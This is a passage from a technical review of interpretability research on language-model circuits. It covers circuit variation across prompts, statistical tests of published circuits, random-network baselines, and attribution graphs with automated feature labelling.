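A better score did not remove the differences between wordings. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt, the subject–verb agreement templates in GPT-2 small fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group and hardly at all between groups. Circuits also depended on the template for IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M. Because people can word a task in countless ways, the team doubts that anyone can find a complete circuit for it. In one case, they patched a circuit from one prompt on another. The circuit should have made the model favour plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

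They checked whether OpenAI's sparse models use one compact circuit for every template, which would avoid the problem. In sparser models, the circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did the circuits for unrelated tasks, so the models may have been reusing the same few parts for everything.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, object to the standard workflow because averaging scores over a dataset treats every prompt as an example of the same computation. The search returns one circuit even when the model uses different computations for different prompts. To test such a case, they mixed addition problems with entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

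| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's circuit fails on the other task, but the mixed search returns a single circuit that works on both. Nearly all of its edges come from the two separate circuits. A researcher who saw only the last row would have no reason to suspect that there are two mechanisms.

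The same thing could happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. They then tested whether a circuit found on one variant was about as faithful on a second variant as the second variant's own circuit. Of 136 pairs across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. Transfer in one direction may mean only that one variant's circuit includes the other's. The seven pairs with no transfer are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms, and four of them came from the 21 IOI pairs.

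These results also make differences in edges less concerning. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, so overlap did not distinguish between them. Wu and colleagues' evidence about templates consists mainly of differences in edges and edge scores, so it would be stronger if they had tested each template's circuit on the other templates.

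Rai and colleagues propose *data-driven circuit discovery*, which groups the prompts before any averaging. For each prompt, their program finds the edges that carry 99% of the total attribution score and compresses this information to 20 numbers. It then clusters similar prompts and runs an ordinary search to find one circuit for each cluster.

In three mixtures of different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. For the seven pairs that failed to transfer, at least 87% of prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant. In four of these pairs, the clusters' circuits also clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Random groups gave a visible boundary in two of the seven. On the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping, even though the team had told the program how many groups to form. The clusters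 are useful as hypotheses about which prompts the model handles differently, and Rai and colleagues present them that way.

### Different circuits with the same function

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for dissimilar circuits by penalising edges they had already used. They found two IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each chose the right name on every test prompt with the rest of the network set to zero. The circuits share 96 edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.041, while random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. The team concludes that many separate mechanisms for the task coexist in the model's normal operation.

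Their removal test makes this doubtful. When they removed the smaller circuit, accuracy dropped to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names, even though 1,193 of the other circuit's edges were still in place. The other circuit therefore did not simply take over. The 96 edges the two circuits share may be essential, or other parts of the network may interfere with what is left. The search may also have assembled routes that work in isolation but that the intact model doesn't use.

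*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* investigates whether circuits that differ without any such penalty still do the same thing. In its main task, a model sees five tokens followed by a target, then ten unrelated tokens, then the first five again, and must predict the target. The experimenters varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with three datasets for each of five frequency conditions (four bands and a mixture of all four), which gave 75 circuits.

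Average edge overlap ranged from 0.37 to 0.76 between bands, depending on the model, and from 0.39 to 0.79 between repeated searches within a band. Changing the band therefore altered the edges only slightly more than repeating the search did. On average, circuits were only two or three percentage points less accurate on other bands than on their own. The experimenters also swapped the residual stream at the last token between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output matched the swapped-in answer at least 94% of the time, as it did when the swap was within a band.

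The one large exception is the biggest model, where circuits found on rarer tokens were 92% accurate on common ones, but circuits found on common tokens were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The experimenters attribute this difference to the common-token circuits being smaller.

Their most prominent figure is harder to interpret. They started with a core shared by all conditions and added edges described as specific to one band. The average gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on that band. But in every model, the added edges closed the entire gap between the core and the full circuit on that band, while the paper reports elsewhere that edges found in only one condition close almost none of this gap. The added edges may therefore have included some that several bands share, which would make the high transfer less surprising.

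A control experiment shows that the tests can detect separate mechanisms. The experimenters trained small transformers in which a cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model copies an answer from the prompt or recalls it from a memorised table. In six models, they first confirmed by ablation that the two rules depended on different parts of the model. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

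Mahale also objects that circuits which do the same thing should fail on the same prompts. In the IOI study, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, almost exactly the rate that unrelated errors would produce. Many of those circuits were barely more accurate than guessing, but errors were nearly unrelated even among the largest circuits, which were right 95% of the time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that pairs agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts in the four larger models, but average accuracy in those models was 88% to 96%, so circuits with unrelated errors would agree on about 79% to 92%. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two circuits perform the same computation, though this does not undermine the swapping experiment.

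### Components, edges and neurons

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits made of whole components with circuits made of individual MLP neurons, using six tasks and five models. They kept the highest-scoring 10% of units on each of 1,000 prompts as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit is the set of units selected on at least half of the prompts. Consistency is the share of a typical prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is set to zero, minus the average loss when other tasks' circuits are set to zero. RelP replaces EAP-IG's gradients with a different backward signal.

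| Units | Search method | Consistency | Specificity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Whole components recur across prompts, but largely because the model relies on them for almost everything it does. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Neurons are much more specific to a task, but few recur across prompts. Learned features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons.

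This is compatible with *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which compares the edges between components. Two circuits can connect the same heads and MLP layers along different edges and still give similar outputs. It is unclear whether circuits with different neurons can also give similar outputs, because setting neurons to zero doesn't show whether those found on one prompt could replace those found on another.

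Overlap is therefore unreliable evidence either way, since circuits with different edges can implement the same mechanism and circuits that share components can implement different ones. Testing a circuit on prompts from the other condition is more informative, especially when the circuit fails. Success is weaker evidence, because Rai and colleagues' mixed circuit worked on two tasks that the model handles differently.

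Agreement between repeated searches also does not rule out errors that a method makes every time. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had a component-level overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

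## Statistical tests of six published circuits

Researchers can also test a finished circuit without rerunning the search that found it. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, did this for six circuits that others had used as benchmarks. Wang and colleagues' tests of completeness and minimality required a search for revealing subsets of the circuit, so the results depended partly on how thoroughly the team searched. The newer tests compare a circuit with a fixed standard and measure how strong the evidence against the circuit is.

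Two of the six circuits are synthetic, so their correct edges are known. One belongs to a Tracr program that computes the proportion of "x" characters, and the other to a Tracr program that reverses a list. The other four circuits come from trained models. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits are in GPT-2 small, and the induction circuit is in a two-layer model without MLP layers. The Docstring circuit is in a four-layer model that also has no MLP layers, and it predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

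### Three requirements for an ideal circuit

A hypothesis test begins with a claim called the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. Shi and colleagues reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. In their first three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal in some respect, so rejecting it is evidence against the circuit. Below, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and s is the score on one prompt, such as the logit difference.

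**Equivalence** requires the circuit and the model to be equally likely to outperform each other. The null hypothesis is

|P(s(C) > s(M)) − 1/2| < 0.1

The test statistic is the distance between 1/2 and the share of prompts on which the circuit scores higher than the full model. Rejecting the null hypothesis means that either the circuit or the full model probably does better on a clear majority of prompts.

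The test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model and ignores the size of the difference. If the model scores 4 on two prompts and the circuit scores 6 and 2, the circuit scores higher half the time and appears equivalent. A circuit that scores 3.99 on every prompt where the model scores 4 never scores higher, so it fails given enough prompts. A perfect copy of the model would also fail if the formula were taken literally, because it would tie every time. The synthetic circuits match their models exactly, so Shi and colleagues count them as equivalent by design.

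The null hypothesis of the **independence** test is that, once the circuit is ablated, the score of the remaining network, s(M ∖ C), is statistically independent of the full model's score, s(M). The test statistic is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect nonlinear relationships as well as linear ones. The experimenters shuffle the model's scores among the prompts many times, and the p-value is the fraction of shuffles that give a higher HSIC than the real scores. A rejection means that the rest of the network still carries some information relevant to the task.

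This test is stricter than checking that performance collapses when the circuit is ablated. Suppose that ablating the IOI circuit reduces the average logit difference to 0, but the remaining model's logit difference is still slightly higher on prompts where the full model's is higher. The circuit would pass a test based on averages but could fail this one.

**Minimality** requires every edge to matter. The effect of removing edge e is

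δ(e) = average of |s(C) − s(C without e)|

To decide how small an edge's effect must be for the edge to count as unnecessary, the experimenters add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of the added edges. They repeat this 10,000 times for the two GPT-2 circuits and 1,000 times for the others. For each real edge, the null hypothesis is that its δ is larger than a random edge's more than 90% of the time. If they reject this hypothesis, they count the edge as unnecessary, and a single unnecessary edge makes the circuit fail. Testing many edges increases the risk of a false positive, so they divide the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of edges they test.

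Wang and colleagues' version of minimality more readily allows backup components. The new test would reject both A and B in the toy network that outputs max(A, B) + D, because removing either one has no effect while the other is present. A circuit that correctly includes backup components can therefore fail the new test.

### Results for the six circuits

| Circuit | Prompts on which the circuit beats the model | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
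|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion | equal by design | 1.00 | passes |
| Tracr, reversal | equal by design | 1.00 | passes |
| Induction | 3% | 0.67 | passes |
| Docstring | 10% | 0.01 | disputed |
| IOI | 24% | 0.01 | fails |
| Greater-Than | 7% | below 0.001 | fails |

The synthetic circuits pass every test, which suggests that the tests can identify an ideal circuit. None of the four natural circuits is equivalent to its model, and equivalence is the only test that all four fail. Shi and colleagues suggest that this may be because each circuit is only a small part of the model. Of the four, only the induction circuit passes the independence test.

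The IOI figure also depends on the ablation method. This test replaced the edges outside the circuit with values from a prompt with other names, and the circuit performed worse than the full model on about three quarters of the prompts. When Miller and colleagues used averages instead, the median score was well above 100%, which suggests that the circuit outperformed the model on more than half of the prompts.

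The main text lists the Docstring circuit as passing minimality, but according to the appendix, only the induction and Tracr circuits pass, and fewer than half of Docstring's edges stand out from random ones. The main text also notes that some of Docstring's edges can be removed without any loss of faithfulness. Random edges have almost no effect in such a small model, so a circuit edge can have a larger effect than they do and still contribute very little.

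Edges that can each be removed alone may still matter when removed together, so the more useful test removes them cumulatively, starting with the least important. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. Some of the unnecessary IOI edges are probably there because Conmy and colleagues were generous when they turned the circuit into a list of edges. The Greater-Than result is consistent with the much smaller circuit that ACDC found for that task. For IOI, faithfulness rose and fell as edges were removed, which Shi and colleagues attribute to components such as the negative name movers.

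Passing one of these tests is weaker evidence than failing it, because a test on too few prompts can miss a real fault. A circuit that beats the model on 2 of 10 prompts passes the equivalence test, with a p-value of about 0.18, but one that wins at the same rate on 100 prompts clearly fails. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss faults. This is a concern for the induction circuit, which passed the independence test on a dataset of only 40 passages. Its HSIC rounds to 0.001, the same as for IOI and Docstring, which both failed. HSIC values from different datasets aren't directly comparable, but the match is a reason to be cautious about the induction circuit's result.

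The induction circuit's success on the minimality test is also less surprising than it looks. Conmy and colleagues found this circuit by running ACDC with zero ablation, which had already removed the kind of edge this test is designed to detect, and the test used zero ablation again. Shi and colleagues propose their minimality test as a principled way to set ACDC's threshold. That would be better than trying many thresholds, but the test could then no longer serve as an independent check on the circuits ACDC finds.

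### Random circuits as a baseline

A faithfulness score is hard to judge without knowing what a random circuit would score. Shi and colleagues therefore add two tests whose null hypothesis is that the published circuit is not clearly better than random ones, so rejecting the null hypothesis now counts in the circuit's favour. They build each random circuit by adding complete paths from the input to the output until it reaches a chosen size.

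The sufficiency test compares the published circuit's faithfulness with that of random circuits. The null hypothesis is that the published circuit is more faithful than a random one less than 90% of the time. With 100 random circuits, the published circuit has to be more faithful than at least 96 of them to pass.

The basic version of the test compares a circuit with random circuits of the same size, and using larger random circuits makes the test harder to pass. The induction and Docstring circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of their models' edges. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than even random circuits containing 90% of GPT-2 small's edges, although Conmy and colleagues' version of the IOI circuit has only about 3% of the model's edges.

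The 90% figure is less impressive than it seems because a random circuit rarely contains every edge of a large one. If each edge had an independent 90% chance of inclusion, a random circuit would contain all of a given 10 edges 35% of the time, but all 262 edges of the Greater-Than circuit only about once in a trillion times. A large circuit can therefore outperform nearly complete copies of the model just because each copy is missing an important edge.

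Shi and colleagues reason that if a circuit contains everything relevant and nothing else, random circuits should be as faithful as the published circuit about as often as they contain it. The induction circuit came closer to this pattern than the Docstring circuit, although the two gave similar results in the plain comparison of faithfulness.

Comparing a circuit with random ones of the same size is still common, but the test is easy to pass. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges, and all 75 outperformed every random set. Even the largest model's common-token circuits passed, though they did poorly on rarer tokens. These random sets were also easier to outperform than Shi and colleagues' random circuits, because edges drawn one by one may not form complete paths through the network.

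The partial necessity test instead compares the damage from removing a published circuit with the damage from removing random circuits. Removing any of the four natural circuits did significantly more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the network. When the random circuits came from the whole model, and so could overlap with the published one, this still held for the induction, IOI and Greater-Than circuits but not for Docstring.

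Shi and colleagues then made the random circuits larger. For IOI and Greater-Than, they found that removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the circuit when they patched in values from a counterfactual prompt, but not when they used zeros. One possible reason is that patching the whole model makes it answer the counterfactual prompt, whereas patching only the circuit mixes signals from two prompts, which may be worse than either. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

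"Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs" concludes that the natural circuits fall short of the ideal but are "far from being random subnetworks". It also cautions that the results hold only for the original experimental set-ups, and that researchers could misuse the tests by trying different versions until a circuit passes.

### Networks with random weights

If a circuit beats random circuits, its edges were chosen well, but this doesn't show that the network learned a mechanism during training. A search picks the best of many candidates, so its result should beat random circuits even in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) raises this concern about interpretability in general. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned the brain of a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social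 situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotional content. The analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some looked significant by chance.

Méloux and colleagues argue that several interpretability methods also find plausible explanations where there is nothing to explain. They cite work showing that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a network, can look sensible even when the network's weights have been randomized. They also cite *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), which studied sparse autoencoders, the auxiliary networks that researchers train to pick out features. In many settings, features from random transformers got interpretability scores similar to those from trained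 ones.

Researchers who use causal abstraction to test whether a network implements an algorithm often rely on an alignment map, a function that locates the algorithm's variables in the network's activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex, under fairly weak assumptions. On the IOI task, their maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

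The problem disappears if the maps have to be linear, but networks may encode some information in ways that linear maps miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Their result applies less to ACDC and similar searches, which swap the outputs of components directly without training a map.

There is less evidence about circuits themselves. Méloux and colleagues rely on an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), which examines every possible circuit in networks small enough to allow it. They report that exhaustive search finds several incompatible explanations even in random networks. These networks are tiny and compute simple logical functions, so it is still unclear how often a search like EAP-IG would find a convincing circuit in a random language model.

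### A test against random networks

The remedy they propose is to apply the same method to randomized versions of the network and compare the results. If r of the B randomized networks yield an explanation that fits at least as well as the one from the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + r) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough to get below the usual threshold.

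Méloux and colleagues tested probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. One set of probes judged whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model. These probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they could not be distinguished at any layer from probes trained on 100 random versions of BERT. Another set predicted each word's part of speech, and only the probes trained on the middle layers did better than those trained on random networks.

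A third experiment gave a positive result. Probes predicted the locations of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, and in the final layers they clearly did better than probes on versions of the model with the same embeddings but random layers above them. The other layers can also contain location information, because much of it is already present in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. Comparing the trained network with these randomized versions separates what it has computed from what was already in the input, which a baseline of random guessing can't do.

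For circuits, the equivalent would be to rerun the whole search on random networks and measure how well each resulting circuit reproduces its own network's behaviour. The results would be harder to interpret than they are for probes. A random network hardly distinguishes "Mary" from "John", so its logit difference is close to 0 and a faithfulness ratio would mean little. KL divergence would also tell us little if the random network gives nearly the same output on every prompt, because almost any circuit would then match it.

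Conmy and colleagues' test on shuffled weights avoided this difficulty by keeping the original model's behaviour as the target. Méloux and colleagues also list milder controls, such as randomizing a single block of the network or using a partly trained version. They advise researchers to report their choice of control, since each rules out a different alternative.

Comparing a circuit with random circuits therefore tests the choice of edges within one network, while comparing it with circuits from random networks tests whether the search finds good-looking circuits in networks that never learned the task. Researchers can run both tests on an automated search. The random-network test is hardly practical for a circuit traced by hand, since Wang and colleagues would have had to repeat their work on each of 20 random networks to get a p-value below 0.05.

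Some researchers would rather fix the individual methods than add statistics. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are statistical remedies introduced case by case. Others would judge explanations by their usefulness, as Shlegeris recommended after causal scrubbing. Méloux and colleagues reply that a benchmark of usefulness also needs a baseline, or it can produce spurious findings too. This seems right, although a downstream task often has an obvious baseline, namely how well people do without the explanation.

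Méloux and colleagues consider beating a random network "a very low bar", because several incompatible explanations of a trained network could all clear it. They also exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. The discovery of the IOI circuit's backup heads showed that it can be hard to tell which circuit research counts as exploratory.

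## Attribution graphs and the automatic labelling of their parts

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which presents a method for exploring a model's circuits. The researchers draw a graph of the steps that lead a model to a single word, then test parts of it by experiment. The graph's nodes are learned features rather than MLP layers or neurons, because a whole layer takes part in many unrelated behaviours and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. To obtain these features, the researchers replace part of the model, so the graph describes the substitute and is only a hypothesis about the original.

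### Replacing the MLP layers

A transcoder is a network trained to imitate an MLP layer. Only a few of its features are active at a time, which tends to make each one easier to describe than a neuron. In the *cross-layer* transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues use, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

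ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a₁ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the activity of the features that read from it, and ŷ_ℓ is the approximation of the MLP's output. E and D are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the difference between ŷ_ℓ and the real output and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

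The team also trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model. When they replaced all of its MLP layers with transcoders, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts, excluding tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence. Small errors in early layers grow as later layers build on them, so the team constructs a closer substitute for each prompt. It reuses the attention patterns and normalization factors from the original model's run, and it adds "error nodes" that correct the transcoders' errors. This version gives exactly the same output as the original by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

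With attention and normalization frozen, each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from node s to node t is

edge = activity of s × weight from s to t

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 into a "say Austin" feature, a "say a capital" feature has an activity of 2 and a weight of 1, and an error node contributes −0.5. The input to "say Austin" is then 1.5 + 2 − 0.5 = 3. These direct effects are linear, but only in the substitute model. Edge attribution patching had to assume that effects were linear, and that assumption was often wrong.

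Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. The researchers ignore the signs of the edges, scale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1, and then add up the strength of all paths to the output. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, the total influence is

A + A² + A³ + …

where A² covers paths of two steps, A³ paths of three, and so on. They keep the nodes and edges with the most influence. The default settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes and reduce the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%.

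### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised the answer as a whole. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the model's computation on this prompt and sorted the features involved into groups. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and both the "Texas" and "say a capital" features activate "say Austin" features. The researchers conclude that the model does reason in two steps, but also uses a shortcut that skips Texas.

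They then tested this account in the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. They also traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features. When they suppressed "Texas" in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

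This is the kind of evidence that Hu and colleagues ask for, since the account correctly predicted both what would change and what would not. The researchers had also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects. But some of the agreement was inevitable, because the procedure holds activity at its altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer must match the direct effects in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's answer.

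Other choices made the tests easier to pass. Ameisen and colleagues typically altered whole groups of features and looked only at the direction of the effects. They tried several layers and used the one where the intervention worked best. They kept attention patterns fixed, so an intervention could not change where the model attends. A graph implies much more precise predictions than these experiments tested.

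An addition problem provides a more demanding prediction. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. This result contradicts the explanation of the 98 but is still consistent with two separate paths.

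Ameisen and colleagues also measured agreement more broadly by ablating features in the original model and comparing the effects on later features with the graph's influence scores. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a fairly good guide to which effects are large. When they made the same changes in the substitute and the original, the results one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore least reliable for long chains of steps, which researchers often want to explain.

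### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from those successes. Ameisen and colleagues describe seven main limitations:

- **Attention.** The graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph attributes the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It omits the matching of "Aunt" with "Aunt" that makes an induction head look there.
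- **Reconstruction errors.** Error nodes have no inputs, so tracing stops at them. On a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.
- **Inactive features.** The graph includes only active features, but an answer may depend on one that another feature has switched off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, for example, which features for familiar names suppress.
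- **Complexity.** Pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes, and the published diagrams simplify them heavily.
- **Level of detail.** Features can be too specific. On twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve.
- **General circuits.** Each graph covers one prompt, and connections that hold across prompts are hard to interpret.
- **Unfaithful mechanisms.** A transcoder can reproduce an MLP layer's outputs by a different method from the one the layer uses.

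The attention problem would severely affect the IOI circuit because its S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, now supports an extension by the research group OpenMOSS that also replaces attention with sparse, interpretable parts.

Replications by other groups give some idea of how far a substitute model can depart from the original. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors report in *The circuits research landscape* (2025) that open-source versions of the method reproduced many of the original findings. They also found that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. For example, other work suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry, but attribution graphs show a set of lookup tables for particular pairs of digits. Both accounts may describe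 the same computation, but someone reading only the graph would not find the helix.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies the method to GPT-2 small's Greater-Than task, where researchers had already identified the important neurons. Those neurons promote years later than the one in the prompt and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, but its effect did not clearly depend on the starting year. It could promote "62" even when the starting year was 1790. Another feature contributed only for starting years between 06 and 14. Goodfire had chosen the features from a single prompt, while the earlier study combined many, so the features might differ from the neurons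 because of either the selection or the transcoder.

### Labelling features by hand

Researchers still have to interpret the pruned graph. They label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the words it promotes, then merge related features into a "supernode". For example, Ameisen and colleagues prompted a model for the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features responded to "digital" in different contexts, but the team grouped them into one supernode because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. They tried several automatic ways of grouping features, but none covered all their cases.

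Most of the interpretation happens in this step, and it is easy to get wrong. For addition, the team could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The plots revealed many mistakes in labels they had based on text examples alone. For instance, they had thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Few other topics allow such a complete check.

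Interpreting an attribution graph by hand is slow. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced reader. Their method, first released in November 2025, is one of three recent attempts to automate the work.

### Probe prompting and swap tests

Birardi and Paulo use a language model only to write four or five extra prompts about the concepts in the original. A program then records how each feature responds to them. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, one feature looks like a detector for the word "is" on the Dallas prompt. On the extra prompts it is active on "is", "the" and "as", which Birardi and Paulo interpret as preparing to output "capital". The program therefore labels it "Say (capital)". It uses fixed rules to give each feature one of four roles and to merge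 features that share a role and a name, so a researcher can trace any label back to the rule that produced it.

The researchers test the labels by suppressing the features associated with one answer and amplifying those associated with another. If the labels "Texas" and "Austin" are correct, amplifying those features in a prompt about Oakland should make the model answer "Austin". Attention can change freely in these experiments, unlike in Anthropic's. As a control, the researchers swap the same number of random features from the same layers.

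| Task | Pairs tested | Successful swaps, labelled features | Successful swaps, random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

A swap counts as successful if any of seven combinations of feature groups works at any of the strengths tried. This rule is lenient, but the team ran the same search with the random features. They developed the method on state capitals and applied it unchanged to the other tasks, so the weaker results on products and paintings probably better indicate how the method would perform on new material.

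For the Dallas prompt, the researchers could also compare the program's supernodes with those a human had made. They used "Austin" as the new answer for prompts about the other 49 states.

| Features amplified | Successful swaps out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Program's supernodes | 40 |
| Human's supernodes | 38 |
| Features with the most influence, regardless of label | 6 |
| Random features | 0 |

The influence baseline is the most informative control because it shows that altering important features is not enough for success. But the comparison with the human covers only half of each swap, because the program always supplied the features to suppress. The program's Dallas supernodes also contain 458 features, while the human's contain 21.

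Success is also weak evidence that the model reasons in two steps, because one of the seven combinations changes only the features for the answer. Amplifying features that promote "Austin" could produce "Austin" even if the "Texas" label were wrong. To test that label, researchers would have to look at swaps of the state features alone.

### ADAG and scores from predicted attributions

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates both the grouping and the descriptions. It traces ordinary MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. An earlier paper by Arora and colleagues, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), found that circuits of neurons can be as sparse as circuits of learned features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement.

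ADAG gives each neuron an "attribution profile" with two parts. With f for the neuron's activity, xᵢ for the embedding of input token i and mⱼ for the logit of possible output j:

input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

contribution to output j = f · ∂mⱼ/∂f

A neuron's profile has two parts: input attributions, which estimate which words made it active, and contributions, which estimate which answers it makes more likely. A person chooses the number of groups, and a clustering algorithm puts two neurons in the same group only if both parts of their profiles are similar. Neurons that respond to the same words but have opposite effects on the answer therefore usually go into separate groups.

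ADAG uses one language model, the explainer, to write several candidate descriptions of a group from its average profile on a set of texts. A second model, the simulator, receives each description and the texts, but not the profile, and predicts the scores in the profile. ADAG rates each description by the correlation between the predicted and actual scores, and keeps the one with the highest correlation.

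The team compared these descriptions with an expert's descriptions of eight groups of neurons that people had chosen for the Dallas prompt in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Description of | Expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, average correlation | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Outputs, average correlation | 0.648 | 0.812 |

Each of the language model's figures is the best of 20 attempts, selected by the same score shown in the table, an advantage the expert did not have. The explainer and simulator also worked from the same texts, so a description could score well by fitting those texts closely. Because the score compares predictions with gradient-based estimates, it tests whether a label matches the graph, not whether the graph matches the model.

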